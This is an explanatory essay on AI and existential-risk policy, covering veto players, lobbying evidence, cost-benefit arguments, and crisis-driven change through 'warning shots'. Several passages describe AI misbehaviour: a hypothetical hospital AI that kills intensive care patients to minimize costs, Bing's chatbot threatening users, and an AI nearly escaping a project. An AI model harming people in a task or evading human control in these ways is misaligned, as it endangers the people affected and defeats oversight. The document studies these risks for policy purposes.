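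Suppose a number from 0 to 10 measures how strictly a country tests powerful AI systems, and current law is at 2. Each veto player has a preferred level and accepts any proposal closer to that level than current law is. The president prefers 6 and accepts any level between 2 and 10. The house prefers 5 and accepts any level between 2 and 8. If only these two have to agree, any level between 2 and 8 can pass. The table shows the effect of adding a senate.

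| Veto players and their preferred levels | Levels that can pass |
|---|---|
| President 6, house 5 | Between 2 and 8 |
| President 6, house 5, senate 5.5 | Between 2 and 8 |
| President 6, house 5, senate 3 | Between 2 and 4 |
| President 6, house 5, senate 1 | None |

A senate at 5.5 makes no difference because its preference lies between those of the president and the house. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed." A senate at 3 rules out most of the possible changes, even though it also wants stricter testing. A senate at 1 blocks anything stricter, and the president and the house block anything weaker.

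In this example, persuading the president to move from 6 to 9 achieves nothing while the senate is at 3, but moving the senate to 5 makes every level up to 8 possible again. This suggests that advocates should work on the veto player least willing to move, who may not be the most sympathetic or famous.

They can also try to change who has a veto. The Single European Act of 1987 replaced unanimity with qualified majority voting on many matters in the European Union's Council of Ministers, so one government could no longer block them. Hundreds of laws followed, and the Union completed its single market within five years. But for treaties on existential risk, every country whose participation is essential is a veto player.

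Removing vetoes can make policies less durable. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the common view that countries with more veto players are better at keeping commitments but worse at adapting. An AI safety law may require a government to do both, since it might have to pass the law quickly and then keep it for decades.

Tsebelis's theory treats the status quo as a fixed point, which fits AI poorly because a law can stay the same while the systems it covers become more dangerous. If better AI made the law at 2 only as protective as a law at 0 used to be, a senate at 3 would accept anything up to 6. Delay can make agreement easier, provided the senate notices the change and there is still time to act.

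### What lobbying achieves in Washington

These theories imply that change should be rare and that rich, well-organized groups should do well. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008) found good evidence that change is rare, but surprisingly little that rich, well-organized groups do well. They picked lobbyists at random, giving more active organizations a higher chance, and asked each to name the latest federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues with 214 sides. They conducted more than 300 interviews between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

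After four years, policy had not changed on 58 issues, had changed modestly on 13 and had changed significantly on 27. This pattern fits the threshold model of Jones and Baumgartner.

The side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47 percent of the issues where the comparison was possible, and the side that spent more on lobbying won on 52 percent. No measure of an individual advocate's resources had a correlation with success as high as 0.10. This is partly because rich groups often faced other rich groups and often had poor groups as allies. One side had a large overall advantage on only 19 issues.

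Money did appear to help in a more detailed analysis. For a side seeking change, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources relative to its opponents raised the estimated chance of some success within two years from 17 to 32 percent. The difference had disappeared after four years.

The president mattered more. Defenders of the status quo had an estimated 88 percent chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance if it was. Presidents may choose fights they expect to win, which would make them look more influential than they are. Even so, someone with a limited budget would probably do better trying to win over the administration than trying to outspend an opponent.

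A proposal can also fail when it has no organized opponents. In May 2000, the House voted to repeal a telephone tax dating from the Spanish-American War, with only two members against. Nearly 100 groups supported repeal and no organized group opposed it. But Senate leaders had other priorities, and by the next session the budget surplus was gone. A theory of interests has trouble explaining this failure, and veto player theory explains it only if budget worries changed what the veto players wanted. Kingdon would explain it as the closing of a policy window.

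Baumgartner and Jones showed how a new public image helped break up the nuclear power monopoly. In the lobbying study, however, reframing an issue rarely changed policy. The two findings are compatible, since the image of nuclear power took much longer to change than the study's four years. On 62 of the 98 issues, lobbyists had started before the study's first two-year period and continued after it.

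### How laws create their own defenders

Policy feedback is the effect of a policy on later politics. For example, a law that gives people money, jobs or authority also gives them a reason to defend it.

Baumgartner and colleagues describe two American examples. Credit unions, which are nonprofit rivals of banks, had a federal regulator whose main purpose was to keep them financially sound. With the regulator's help and a friendly small-town image, they repeatedly beat the much richer banks. The banks had their own protected arrangement in student lending, where the government guaranteed their loans and they took no risk. Students paid more than they would have by borrowing directly from the government. The banks defended this system successfully for years, until Congress ended it for new loans in 2010.

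This mechanism partly explains why money seemed to matter so little in the lobbying study. Rich groups had already shaped many of the laws in earlier rounds and only needed those laws to stay the same.

An advocate can use policy feedback by designing a law that gives some people a reason to defend it later. For example, a new agency or a requirement for outside testing of AI would create jobs that depend on the policy. A law's design also affects how many people oppose it, as the seat belt interlock showed.

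Feedback is likely to be weaker for existential risk because the main beneficiaries don't notice the benefit the way retirees notice a pension. Nobody knows that a safety rule prevented a pandemic. The policy's defenders would mostly be people paid to carry it out, who have an interest in keeping it going. A testing company would defend compulsory testing whether or not the tests caught dangerous models.

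### Groups that cannot organize

The lobbying study included only issues on which at least one organization was already active, so its results cannot be used to estimate how often a group fails because it has no lobbyist. According to a review from the Cato Institute, money let groups take part in Washington politics but did not bring them victory, and the issues of the poor were missing from the agenda. Future generations are in a worse position because they cannot organize at all.

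Other people can lobby on their behalf. By Olson's logic, citizens groups are harder to form, but they were the largest category of organization in the study, with 329 of the 1,244 major participants. On average, they spent less than a fifth as much on lobbying as business corporations did. Coalitions of citizens groups with unions or professional associations faced business interests on 16 issues and won on seven of them.

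Existential risk is also unusual because the people who would pay for prevention share the danger. The head of an AI company could not escape human extinction the way a factory owner can escape pollution by living upwind. That gives developers a stronger interest in safety than their place in Wilson's grid suggests. Each company still keeps most of the profit from moving faster and bears only part of the risk, so it may race ahead even if it would prefer that everyone slow down. There are few enough companies to overcome Olson's collective action problem, and advocates may find some willing to support a rule that also binds all their rivals.

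## The case for expert-led precaution

Politicians have little incentive to deal with a danger that few voters think about and few groups have organized to fight. Supporters of expert-led precaution want specialists to identify such dangers and officials to act on their advice before the public demands action.

Expert-led precaution has sometimes worked. The geochemist Clair Patterson built a network of people concerned about lead in the environment, and the atmospheric scientists Paul Crutzen, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina documented the depletion of the ozone layer. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) credits small, committed groups like these with giving scientific societies, and later international organizations, the signal to react. But scientists could measure both lead and ozone, and some existential risks have nothing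 comparable to measure.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, explains why governments might need experts to take the lead. The title plays on the "tragedy of the commons," in which people who share a resource, such as a fishery, each gain by taking more, and together they ruin it. Societies can solve these problems if they learn from experience to act together. Wiener co-wrote a 2005 book review that describes some of the ways they do this. People can tell from rising prices that a resource is getting scarce, and users monitor each other and punish anyone who takes too much. But a rare catastrophe may come without warning and leave no time to adapt. Wiener calls the misperception and mismanagement of such risks the tragedy of the uncommons, and names three causes.

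The unavailability heuristic leads people to neglect dangers when they cannot easily think of examples, even if the hazards are fairly familiar. According to *High impact low probability events*, a research review, homeowners in flood-prone areas frequently avoid buying insurance, and building owners take earthquake protection less seriously than engineers do. But after a catastrophe, people often overestimate the risk of similar events.

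Another is mass numbing. People feel most concern for a single identified victim, and their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. The death of everyone is too large to imagine the way we can imagine one child trapped in a well.

The last is underdeterrence, in which the threat of punishment is too weak to make people careful. Courts can fine a company for a chemical spill, but none would be left to punish anyone after human extinction. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) argues that politicians likewise have little reason to consider exotic risks, because they are very unlikely to face scrutiny later for ignoring them. Better information might reduce the effect of the unavailability heuristic, but it would not fix underdeterrence, since a well-informed executive would still know that nobody could sue.

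Wiener argues that the inability to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty. Governments can often revise a rule that they made under uncertainty, as they did with seat belts. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener 2020) recommends revising rules in this way for many risks, but not for those that could end civilization.

Lessons from moderate disasters seem to transfer poorly to much bigger ones. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* compared 45 pairs of floods or droughts that hit the same area at different times. Risk management generally reduced the damage. But when the second event was much more severe than the first, it almost always did more harm, often because it exceeded what the levees and reservoirs could handle. In two cases the second event did less damage despite being much more severe, thanks to better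 governance and heavy investment.

Wiener also argues that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, so officials who wait for public pressure will do too little. This reverses the usual view among scholars of risk, who often worry that the public will overreact to vivid dangers. Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades*, for example, proposed insulating civil servants from mass demands for regulation. Wiener's argument may fit AI less well than other risks, because many members of the public also tell pollsters that they are worried about AI, though such answers are weak evidence that the issue is salient to them.

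### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward prevention. They combined county results from the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with data on disaster damage and federal spending. They followed the same counties over time and adjusted for national trends to estimate whether the president's party gained votes where disaster spending rose.

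Relief spending won votes. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, and an extra vote cost about $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

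Preparedness was a good investment, however. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 percent more on it over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by about $49 million, or $7.37 for each extra dollar. Projects wear out but keep reducing damage in later cycles, and including those benefits raised the estimated return to about $15 per dollar. This is an average, so the best unfunded project might return less.

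Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. They gave no detectable credit for collective relief, such as clearing debris. They also did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so delay is probably not the main explanation. This is discouraging for existential risk, because preventing extinction protects everyone but pays no one directly. It also suggests that Wiener's explanation is incomplete, since Americans have plenty of experience with floods and hurricanes and still did not vote for prevention.

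In 2022, Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor reached the more hopeful conclusion that legislators underestimated how much voters cared about preparedness. Their research is summarized in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. If they are right, advocates could make progress just by correcting politicians' beliefs about voters. Both findings could be true if people like preparedness but do not choose a president because of it.

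### Giving experts a place in government

One way to act on this view is to create bodies that look for dangers in advance. Wiener and the risk analyst John Graham suggested a "council of risk analysts" in 1995, and the World Bank later cited the idea when it recommended national risk boards. The council would also settle conflicts between agencies, because a precaution against one danger can create another. Early air bags saved adults but killed some children, and part of the solution was to move children to the back seat. With existential risk, both dangers might be catastrophic. In the 2005 review, Wiener pointed out that trying to deflect an asteroid could make the collision worse.

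Another way is to change the rules for analysis inside agencies. US agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, following a White House document called Circular A-4. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) proposed adding guidance to it on catastrophic and existential risks. The paper also proposed nonbinding principles for agencies, such as not ignoring a risk just because its probability falls below some arbitrary threshold. A new executive order would require each relevant agency to report every year on the risks in its area and propose ways to reduce them. Rules like these are easy to reverse. The Biden administration revised Circular A-4 in 2023, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to restore the older version.

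Other proposals would give future people a representative. The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill have suggested citizens' assemblies with a mandate to represent future generations, and formal assessments of how a law would affect them. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* also considers commissioners and parliamentary committees, and mentions new bodies in Finland, Singapore and the United Kingdom that are concerned with the future. It traces political short-termism to politicians' lack of knowledge, their motives, and institutions that reward quick results. A research office would help inform politicians, but one who faces an election next year might still ignore its findings.

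These bodies would need enough power to influence policy. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 and discontinued it after one five-year term. A stronger commission could be a veto player, which would help if the main threat were a reckless new policy. It would help less with AI, because companies can create new dangers without any new law.

### The cost-benefit argument

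Some philosophers justify spending on existential risk by the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, think this argument demands too much. If the loss of future generations outweighed nearly everything else, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject this. Shulman and Thornley instead apply the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use for safety rules.

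The argument starts with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of risk over the next 100 years: 10 percent for existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of at least 17 percent that some catastrophe kills 5 billion people or more, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

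Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The table shows how they value that reduction.

| Step in the calculation | Result |
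|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death | At least 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected American lives saved, out of 330 million people | At least 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years | $646 billion |

The benefits exceed the costs even at $7 million per life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, and a high discount rate of 7 percent. About 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

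The weakest number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. The argument for it is that, in a huge imagined set of worlds like ours, the package would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. If the true figure were one in 2,000, the benefit under the conservative assumptions would be $323 billion, and the package would fail the cost-benefit test.

The pandemic measures, which make up most of the cost, have a stronger justification, one that doesn't require guessing the probability of an unprecedented event. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have come about once a century, which implies an annual risk of about 1 percent. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so reducing that risk by a fifth, or 0.2 percentage points, would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

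Shulman and Thornley also argue that their policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on the value of future generations, because the most effective measures already pass the test and additional measures partly duplicate them. For example, if the risk from engineered pathogens is 1 percent this decade, and safer research and wastewater monitoring would each halve it, the first measure adopted removes 0.5 percentage points and the second only 0.25. Refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization are an exception, because they would save few people alive today. Even so, if Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for such projects, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them.

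Shulman and Thornley think their policy is feasible partly because cost-benefit analysis is already a standard tool. But Circular A-4 applies to regulations, and most of their package is public spending, which Congress would still need to fund even if an agency followed the circular perfectly.

### From research to implementation

A calculation like this must go through several steps before it makes anybody safer. A forum post, *The x-risk policy pipeline & interventions for improving it*, maps in a diagram the steps from existential risk research to well-implemented policy, with examples of who works on each and ways to help them. Its author spent no more than 30 minutes on the diagram and warned that it makes the process look simpler and more one-way than it is. In practice, officials often ask researchers for help with a decision they already have to make.

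The pipeline is still a useful way to find where effort is being wasted. If a research project has an 80 percent chance of producing a sound proposal, and that proposal has a 20 percent chance of reaching the agenda, then a 50 percent chance of adoption, then a 50 percent chance of working in practice, the project has a 4 percent chance of success. Perfect research would raise this to 5 percent, but doubling the chance of reaching the agenda would raise it to 8 percent. Some advocates think that AI policy is in this position and that research is no longer the constraint.

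### Can such estimates justify anything?

The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package would cost at most $10 billion. On their conservative assumptions, it would be worth the money if it had a one in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so a critic could reasonably ask whether any spending would fail this test.

The problem is worse when a distribution has a fat tail, because a few extreme scenarios can dominate the calculation. In the 2005 review, Wiener noted that the number of imaginable catastrophes grows as people consider lower probabilities. If the end of all life counts as an infinite loss, even the most far-fetched catastrophe seems to justify unlimited spending. Finite values also vary widely. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, valued human extinction at $600 trillion by counting 6 billion living people and 6 billion future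 ones at $50,000 each. At the $7 million per life that US agencies were using, the living alone would be worth $42 quadrillion, 70 times Posner's figure.

Counting only present people at standard values at least limits how much reducing risk can be worth. On Shulman and Thornley's conservative figures, eliminating all of the decade's catastrophic risk would be worth about $12 trillion to the United States, a large but finite sum. Phillips-Robins would also require agencies to justify a policy in words when the numbers depend on a tiny chance of a huge loss. Neither safeguard stops an advocate from inventing a small probability, but other people can check the written explanation.

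*Hayek on complexity, uncertainty and pandemic response* objects that precautions against every possible catastrophe could cost as much as the catastrophes themselves. That is a good argument against funding everything, but a government could still rank the precautions and fund the best ones. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King make a more basic objection. They think it misleading to describe catastrophic pandemics or nuclear annihilation in terms of probabilities at all. Phillips-Robins replies that officials who refuse to estimate a risk still have to decide whether to regulate it, just as a pedestrian at a crosswalk has to either cross or wait. This is true, but it gives no reason to trust officials' estimates.

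### When experts disagree or miss the danger

Experts give very different estimates of existential risk from AI. Ord's is 10 percent for the century, while Founders Pledge cites a range of 0.1 to 1 percent from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Replacing Ord's figure with 1 percent lowers the combined risk per decade from about 1.85 to 0.9 percent. To achieve the same reduction, Shulman and Thornley's package would then have to eliminate about 11 percent of the total risk instead of 5 percent. That is harder but not absurd, so people who disagree about AI could still support the package. They would have much more trouble agreeing on an expensive measure such as a long halt to AI development.

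Experts can also miss a danger together. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* recounts how members of the British Academy wrote to the Queen that the 2008 financial crisis reflected "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people." In January 2020, business groups at the World Economic Forum rated infectious disease far below climate change as a global risk. The United Kingdom was supposedly among the countries best prepared for a pandemic, but it handled Covid-19 less well than people had hoped.

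These failures are a good reason to consult a wide range of specialists. Pandemic experts, including the adviser whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed in late 2019, had been warning of something like Covid-19 for years. Governments can also invest in measures, such as emergency food supplies, that help in many disasters and do not depend on predicting the right one.

### Public consent

The more a body is insulated from public opinion, the less voters can do if it makes a mistake or serves its own interests. Experts also have no special authority to decide how much freedom or money people should give up for safety. Drivers, for example, rejected the seat belt interlock even though belts save lives.

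Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that people might fear longtermists (those particularly concerned with the long-term future) would use government power to impose heavy burdens on the present generation. They answer that longtermists should commit to supporting only policies that pass a cost-benefit test, which would include whatever citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If longtermists want more, they should persuade the public to value it.

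Persuasion might work. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), 23 percent of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50 percent among people prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent among those told to assume that future life would be much better than today's. But people who agree in a survey may still be unwilling to pay higher taxes.

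### When officials ignore the analysis

Governments often have good evidence for prevention and do little with it. Before the 1988 election, the US federal government spent 28 cents on disaster preparedness for every dollar of relief. By the 2004 election cycle, the figure was 1 cent, or 5 cents including firefighting grants that were mostly related to terrorism. Covid-19 did not change priorities much. Shulman and Thornley found only about $2 billion of new spending on prevention in a 2022 pandemic law, and Congress dropped another $2.7 billion from a larger bill.

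Requiring agencies to do more analysis may not help. Phillips-Robins notes that agencies already have to hold annual meetings to set priorities and report their plans to the White House, and that this seems to have little effect. The hope is that public reports on catastrophic risk would attract attention from Congress and outside groups, which could then pressure the agencies.

Courts can give cost-benefit analysis some legal force, and they have struck down US regulations because agencies gave too little consideration to costs and benefits. But lawsuits work better for blocking rules than for starting them. A company can sue over a safety rule whose costs far exceed its benefits, while a citizen usually has a much harder time forcing an agency to write a new rule. Shulman and Thornley therefore do not expect analysis to succeed by itself. They want altruistic people to draw attention to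 the danger, build public support and get prevention onto the agenda.

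## The case for preparing for a crisis

Officials who ignore good analysis in quiet times may want it badly in an emergency. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, bases a strategy for AI policy on this idea. Its central claim is that governments adopt policies from outside the Overton window mostly because advocates make skillful use of a crisis.

### Why officials wait

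According to the essay, getting meetings in Washington is easier than newcomers often expect. Anyone can book one with congressional staff without impressive credentials, and meeting the members is not much harder. Policymakers at every level have now heard the arguments about AI risk, and many seem to agree in principle, but nothing happens. The essay attributes this to policymakers waiting for a crisis that will bring up the issue anyway, because they think that pushing earlier is usually pointless and sometimes counterproductive. Newcomers tend to conclude instead that they have met the wrong people, or that a lobbyist is working against them.

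Waiting for a crisis makes sense in a system with many veto points, because a major change needs many busy people to work on it at the same time, and each wastes effort if the others don't join in. A crisis shows all of them at once that it is time to act.

Friedman wrote that only a crisis, "actual or perceived," produces real change, and that what people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around." The essay's author agrees at "about 90% strength," because other things can occasionally produce real change too. The advice for people who want radical change has five steps:

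1. Wait for an opportunity.
2. Work out how people are likely to see a new crisis.
3. Let weak opportunities pass, to avoid looking like a crank.
4. When a good enough crisis comes, point out that you predicted it. This works better if it is true, so publish your predictions beforehand.
5. Hand over a binder of finished proposals.

The third step is that asking officials in Washington to help shift the Overton window hurts an advocate's reputation. Officials are willing to share an unorthodox opinion in private, but they take such a request as a sign that the advocate doesn't understand how policy changes, and they stop listening while remaining friendly. One reader of the essay replied that officials often support a slow campaign to shift the window if the advocate admits that this is the plan, and gave the conservative legal movement and renewable energy as examples.

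The essay gives three American examples. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance powers, the month after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2008 it approved a huge bank rescue three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. For several months during Covid-19, the United States came close to having a universal basic income.

These cases show that a government can act very quickly after a shock, but not how often a shock leads to no policy change, because the author picked cases where policy changed. In all three, the government was also responding to harm that people could already see, and the pandemic payments soon ended. A rule to prevent extinction would have to come before the harm and might have to last for decades. The bank rescue is the best illustration of an idea lying around, since Treasury officials had drafted an emergency plan to buy banks'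 bad assets that spring. But those officials already worked in the department that would carry it out, which is a big advantage over an outside advocate with a prepared plan.

### How the model differs from Kingdon's

One reader pointed out that political scientists, including Kingdon, had already written a good deal about such crises, which they call focusing events. In both the essay and Kingdon's account, proposals wait for a problem, and an entrepreneur joins the two during a window that soon closes. The solution may fit the problem only loosely. For example, after the sedative thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, Congress required drug makers to prove that their products worked, although thalidomide's problem was that it was unsafe.

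The essay leaves out most of Kingdon's other ways to open a policy window, such as an election or an expiring law. Another reader gave the second Trump administration as a counterexample because it had made many changes from outside the Overton window without an immediate crisis. A defender could answer that the administration's supporters perceived a crisis, but if anything people feel strongly about counts as one, the model fits every case and predicts nothing. It is more useful to reserve the word for sudden, harmful events and accept that elections are another route to radical change.

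Under this restricted model, a crisis starts policy change, officials decide on it in a hurry, and inertia blocks it the rest of the time. Advocates' work is most effective before the crisis, when there is time to write good proposals. An advocate who took this too literally might ignore other opportunities, such as a friendly new administration or the annual defense bill that included the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act.

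### Would people recognize a warning shot?

The strategy depends on people understanding what the crisis means. Holly Elmore, in *Regulation cannot be written in blood alone*, argues that by default they won't. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, and has often heard allies say that they just have to hope for warning shots. Elmore thinks that an event works as a warning shot only if it meets three conditions:

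- It gives people information that they already knew would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action.
- They can recognize this quickly.
- It points to an appropriate next step.

In Elmore's scenario, an AI system that runs hospital equipment kills several thousand intensive care patients because it calculated that their deaths would minimize costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power outage, another blames a bad firmware update, and a patient's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of the people who believe the investigators start a debate about end-of-life care instead.

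Elmore's example of a successful warning shot is the release of ChatGPT. Elmore already had firm views about what it would mean if a machine could hold a conversation, and within months had left a job in another field to start PauseAI US. Millions of other people saw the same product and did not react this way. This fits the claim that a warning shot's effect depends mostly on how people were thinking beforehand, though one campaigner's experience is weak evidence about the public.

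*What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, by the writer Gwern, makes a more basic objection: whether an event is a warning shot depends on how people interpret it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, a worried observer could see a developer that had lost control of its product, but many people saw a funny bug that Microsoft would soon patch. Gwern reserves the term for events in which nothing terrible happens, so anyone can treat the lack of harm as reassurance. People do the same with the near misses of the Cold War, arguing that the danger can't have been so great if no city was bombed. Someone who promises to take a risk seriously after a warning shot therefore hasn't committed to being convinced by any particular event.

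In terms of Jones and Baumgartner's threshold model, a near miss can add to the pressure for change or reduce it, depending on who interprets it. Industrial accidents often follow a fault that staff had got used to because it caused no harm the first few times.

Gwern's objection applies best to near misses. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) points out that writers use the term "warning shot" inconsistently, and one definition it quotes requires a global catastrophe. Thousands of deaths would be much harder to dismiss than a rude chatbot. After a disaster on that scale, Elmore's hospital scenario is the greater worry, because people may accept that something terrible happened but blame the wrong cause.

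*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) turns these doubts into a checklist of conditions an event must meet to produce an effective response. The event has to be likely, early enough, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI, and it must turn them against further AI development. Somebody must also have a legitimate response ready. The table compares some possible events.

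| Possible event | What would make it effective | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic caused with AI's help | Sudden, deadly and frightening | Hard to trace to AI, and governments may want more AI for medical research |
| AI in military command | Shows commanders what AI can do | Gradual and mostly secret, and armies like the results |
| Armed robots used against civilians | Disturbing footage | People may get used to it gradually, or blame the police and the robot makers |
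| Much better software for military drones | A leap that defense officials would notice | Rivals may invest more to keep up |
| AI-driven cyberattack on power or water | Disrupts daily life, and AI's role may be easy to detect | Familiar kind of threat, and people may blame a hostile state or want AI for defense |

In most of these cases, people could reasonably decide that more AI is the answer to the danger. However, the checklist sets a high bar because it is meant to find events that would lead governments to restrain AI development. If an AI-assisted pandemic led only to compulsory screening of DNA orders, it would not meet that bar, even though the screening would reduce another existential risk.

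### The catastrophe may come first

Even a clear warning doesn't help if it comes too late. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares today's situation to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without realizing that mercury is poisoning them. If an AI nearly escaped from a careful international project, the people running it might learn enough to prevent the next escape, whereas the alchemists could watch one accident after another and learn very little.

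A disaster might also take up time governments need. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that a severe pandemic could keep officials fully occupied while AI companies kept working at nearly their usual pace.

There are reasons to expect some smaller failures before a catastrophe. Developers replace their models often, and each model is much better at some things than others, so one might attempt something harmful and fail. *Warning shots*, an August 2026 post, counts that year's incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a mild example. It is much harder to estimate the chance that a usable crisis will come before the catastrophe.

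The same post argues that governments may not need a disaster to act. With most past dangers, politicians could wait because they were unlikely to be among the victims. A single AI incident could kill everyone, so politicians who understood this would treat it as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. The post mainly compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose destructive power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament.

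Leaders can act on a scientific prediction without waiting for a disaster, as they did with nuclear weapons. But the US government responded to the prediction by building the bomb, partly because it feared that Germany would build it first, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on the details of disarmament. Leaders who come to believe in the power of advanced AI might likewise decide to get it before their rivals do.

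### A ready plan for the wrong problem

A crisis can also lead to a large change for the worse. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 followed the Friedman model closely. From the late 1990s, a group of foreign policy thinkers had argued that the United States should remove Saddam Hussein, whom they suspected of developing weapons of mass destruction. George W. Bush had campaigned on a "humble" foreign policy. His administration included several members of the group, but also a cautious secretary of state, Colin Powell, and many people with other priorities.

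Iraq had no part in the attacks of September 11, but they seemed to confirm the group's general outlook that hostile regimes endangered Americans and that the United States should use its power against them. The attacks also made the group's specific proposal much easier to argue for. The United States invaded Iraq, found none of the weapons programs it had cited, and made the occupation harder by disbanding the Iraqi army.

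This should worry anyone who plans to exploit a crisis, because a shock can empower whichever faction it appears to vindicate, even if the faction's plan has little to do with the event. Europeans likewise turned sharply against genetically modified food after the outbreak of mad cow disease, which AI Impacts rates as having low relevance to genetic modification. If a terrorist used AI to make a weapon, power might shift to people who fear AI systems will escape human control, or equally to people who want the military to build stronger AI as fast as possible.

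The Iraq case is slightly encouraging in one respect, because after an attack with hijacked airliners, officials worried about far deadlier attacks with smallpox or nuclear weapons. A moderate AI disaster could similarly make officials think about extinction, although Covid-19 did little to make them prepare for worse pandemics.

Refusing to prepare is unlikely to prevent a bad response to a crisis, since other groups will have their own proposals ready. The risk of a bad response makes preparation more valuable, and advocates need to prepare criticisms of the likely bad ideas as well as good ideas of their own.

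### What preparation would consist of

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a crisis comes in time and people understand it. If the chance of a good response to such a crisis is 10 percent, the strategy has a 2 percent chance of success. Preparation that raises the chance of a good response to 50 percent raises the total to 10 percent, a fivefold improvement. Drafting policies in advance cannot raise the total above 20 percent, because it does not make such a crisis more likely.

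The most detailed plan for AI comes from the British think tank Chatham House. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding international rules close to impossible in normal times. They compare the 2008 financial crisis, a 2017 cyberattack and Covid-19, and conclude that good responses depend on how people frame the event, whether someone has legitimate authority to act, whether channels for cooperation already exist, and whether the main powers' incentives align. Crises speed up the use of existing institutions but rarely create new ones.

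The best-known kind of preparation that Wilkinson and colleagues propose is an "off-the-shelf" treaty. Governments would settle its core in advance and leave other parts modular, so negotiators could fit them to the crisis. Harder questions, such as enforcement and who pays, could be settled later. Their example is a 2016 agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, for which a US-led draft had been ready for years. The case shows the value of having a draft, but adoption depended on political agreement, which Kingdon's framework covers and a strict crisis model does not. Wilkinson and colleagues also want states to agree on key obligations at the drafting stage, and the rivalry that blocks a treaty could easily block that too. Independent experts could still write a draft without waiting for governments.

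At home, governments would define the conditions that activate emergency powers. These powers might let officials demand data quickly or temporarily restrict an AI system, subject to courts and transparency rules. AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test AI models, would get a formal role in responding to crises and the money to carry it out. Developers would build in ways to shut their systems down, because otherwise a government could decide to stop a dangerous system without anyone knowing how to do it.

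Other measures address Elmore's hospital problem. Allied countries could investigate incidents jointly and publish a shared account of the cause. AI companies, which hold most of the relevant information, could set up emergency channels to governments. Officials could rehearse what they would tell the public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes a related framework for tracking signs that humans are losing control of AI and reporting them to policymakers. Agreeing on such signs in advance would also help with Gwern's objection, because people would find it harder to dismiss an event they had already listed as alarming.

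Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and contain little about coordinating with others after one. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would maintain a list of possible crises, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for them. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organization would then do, and what resources it had set aside.

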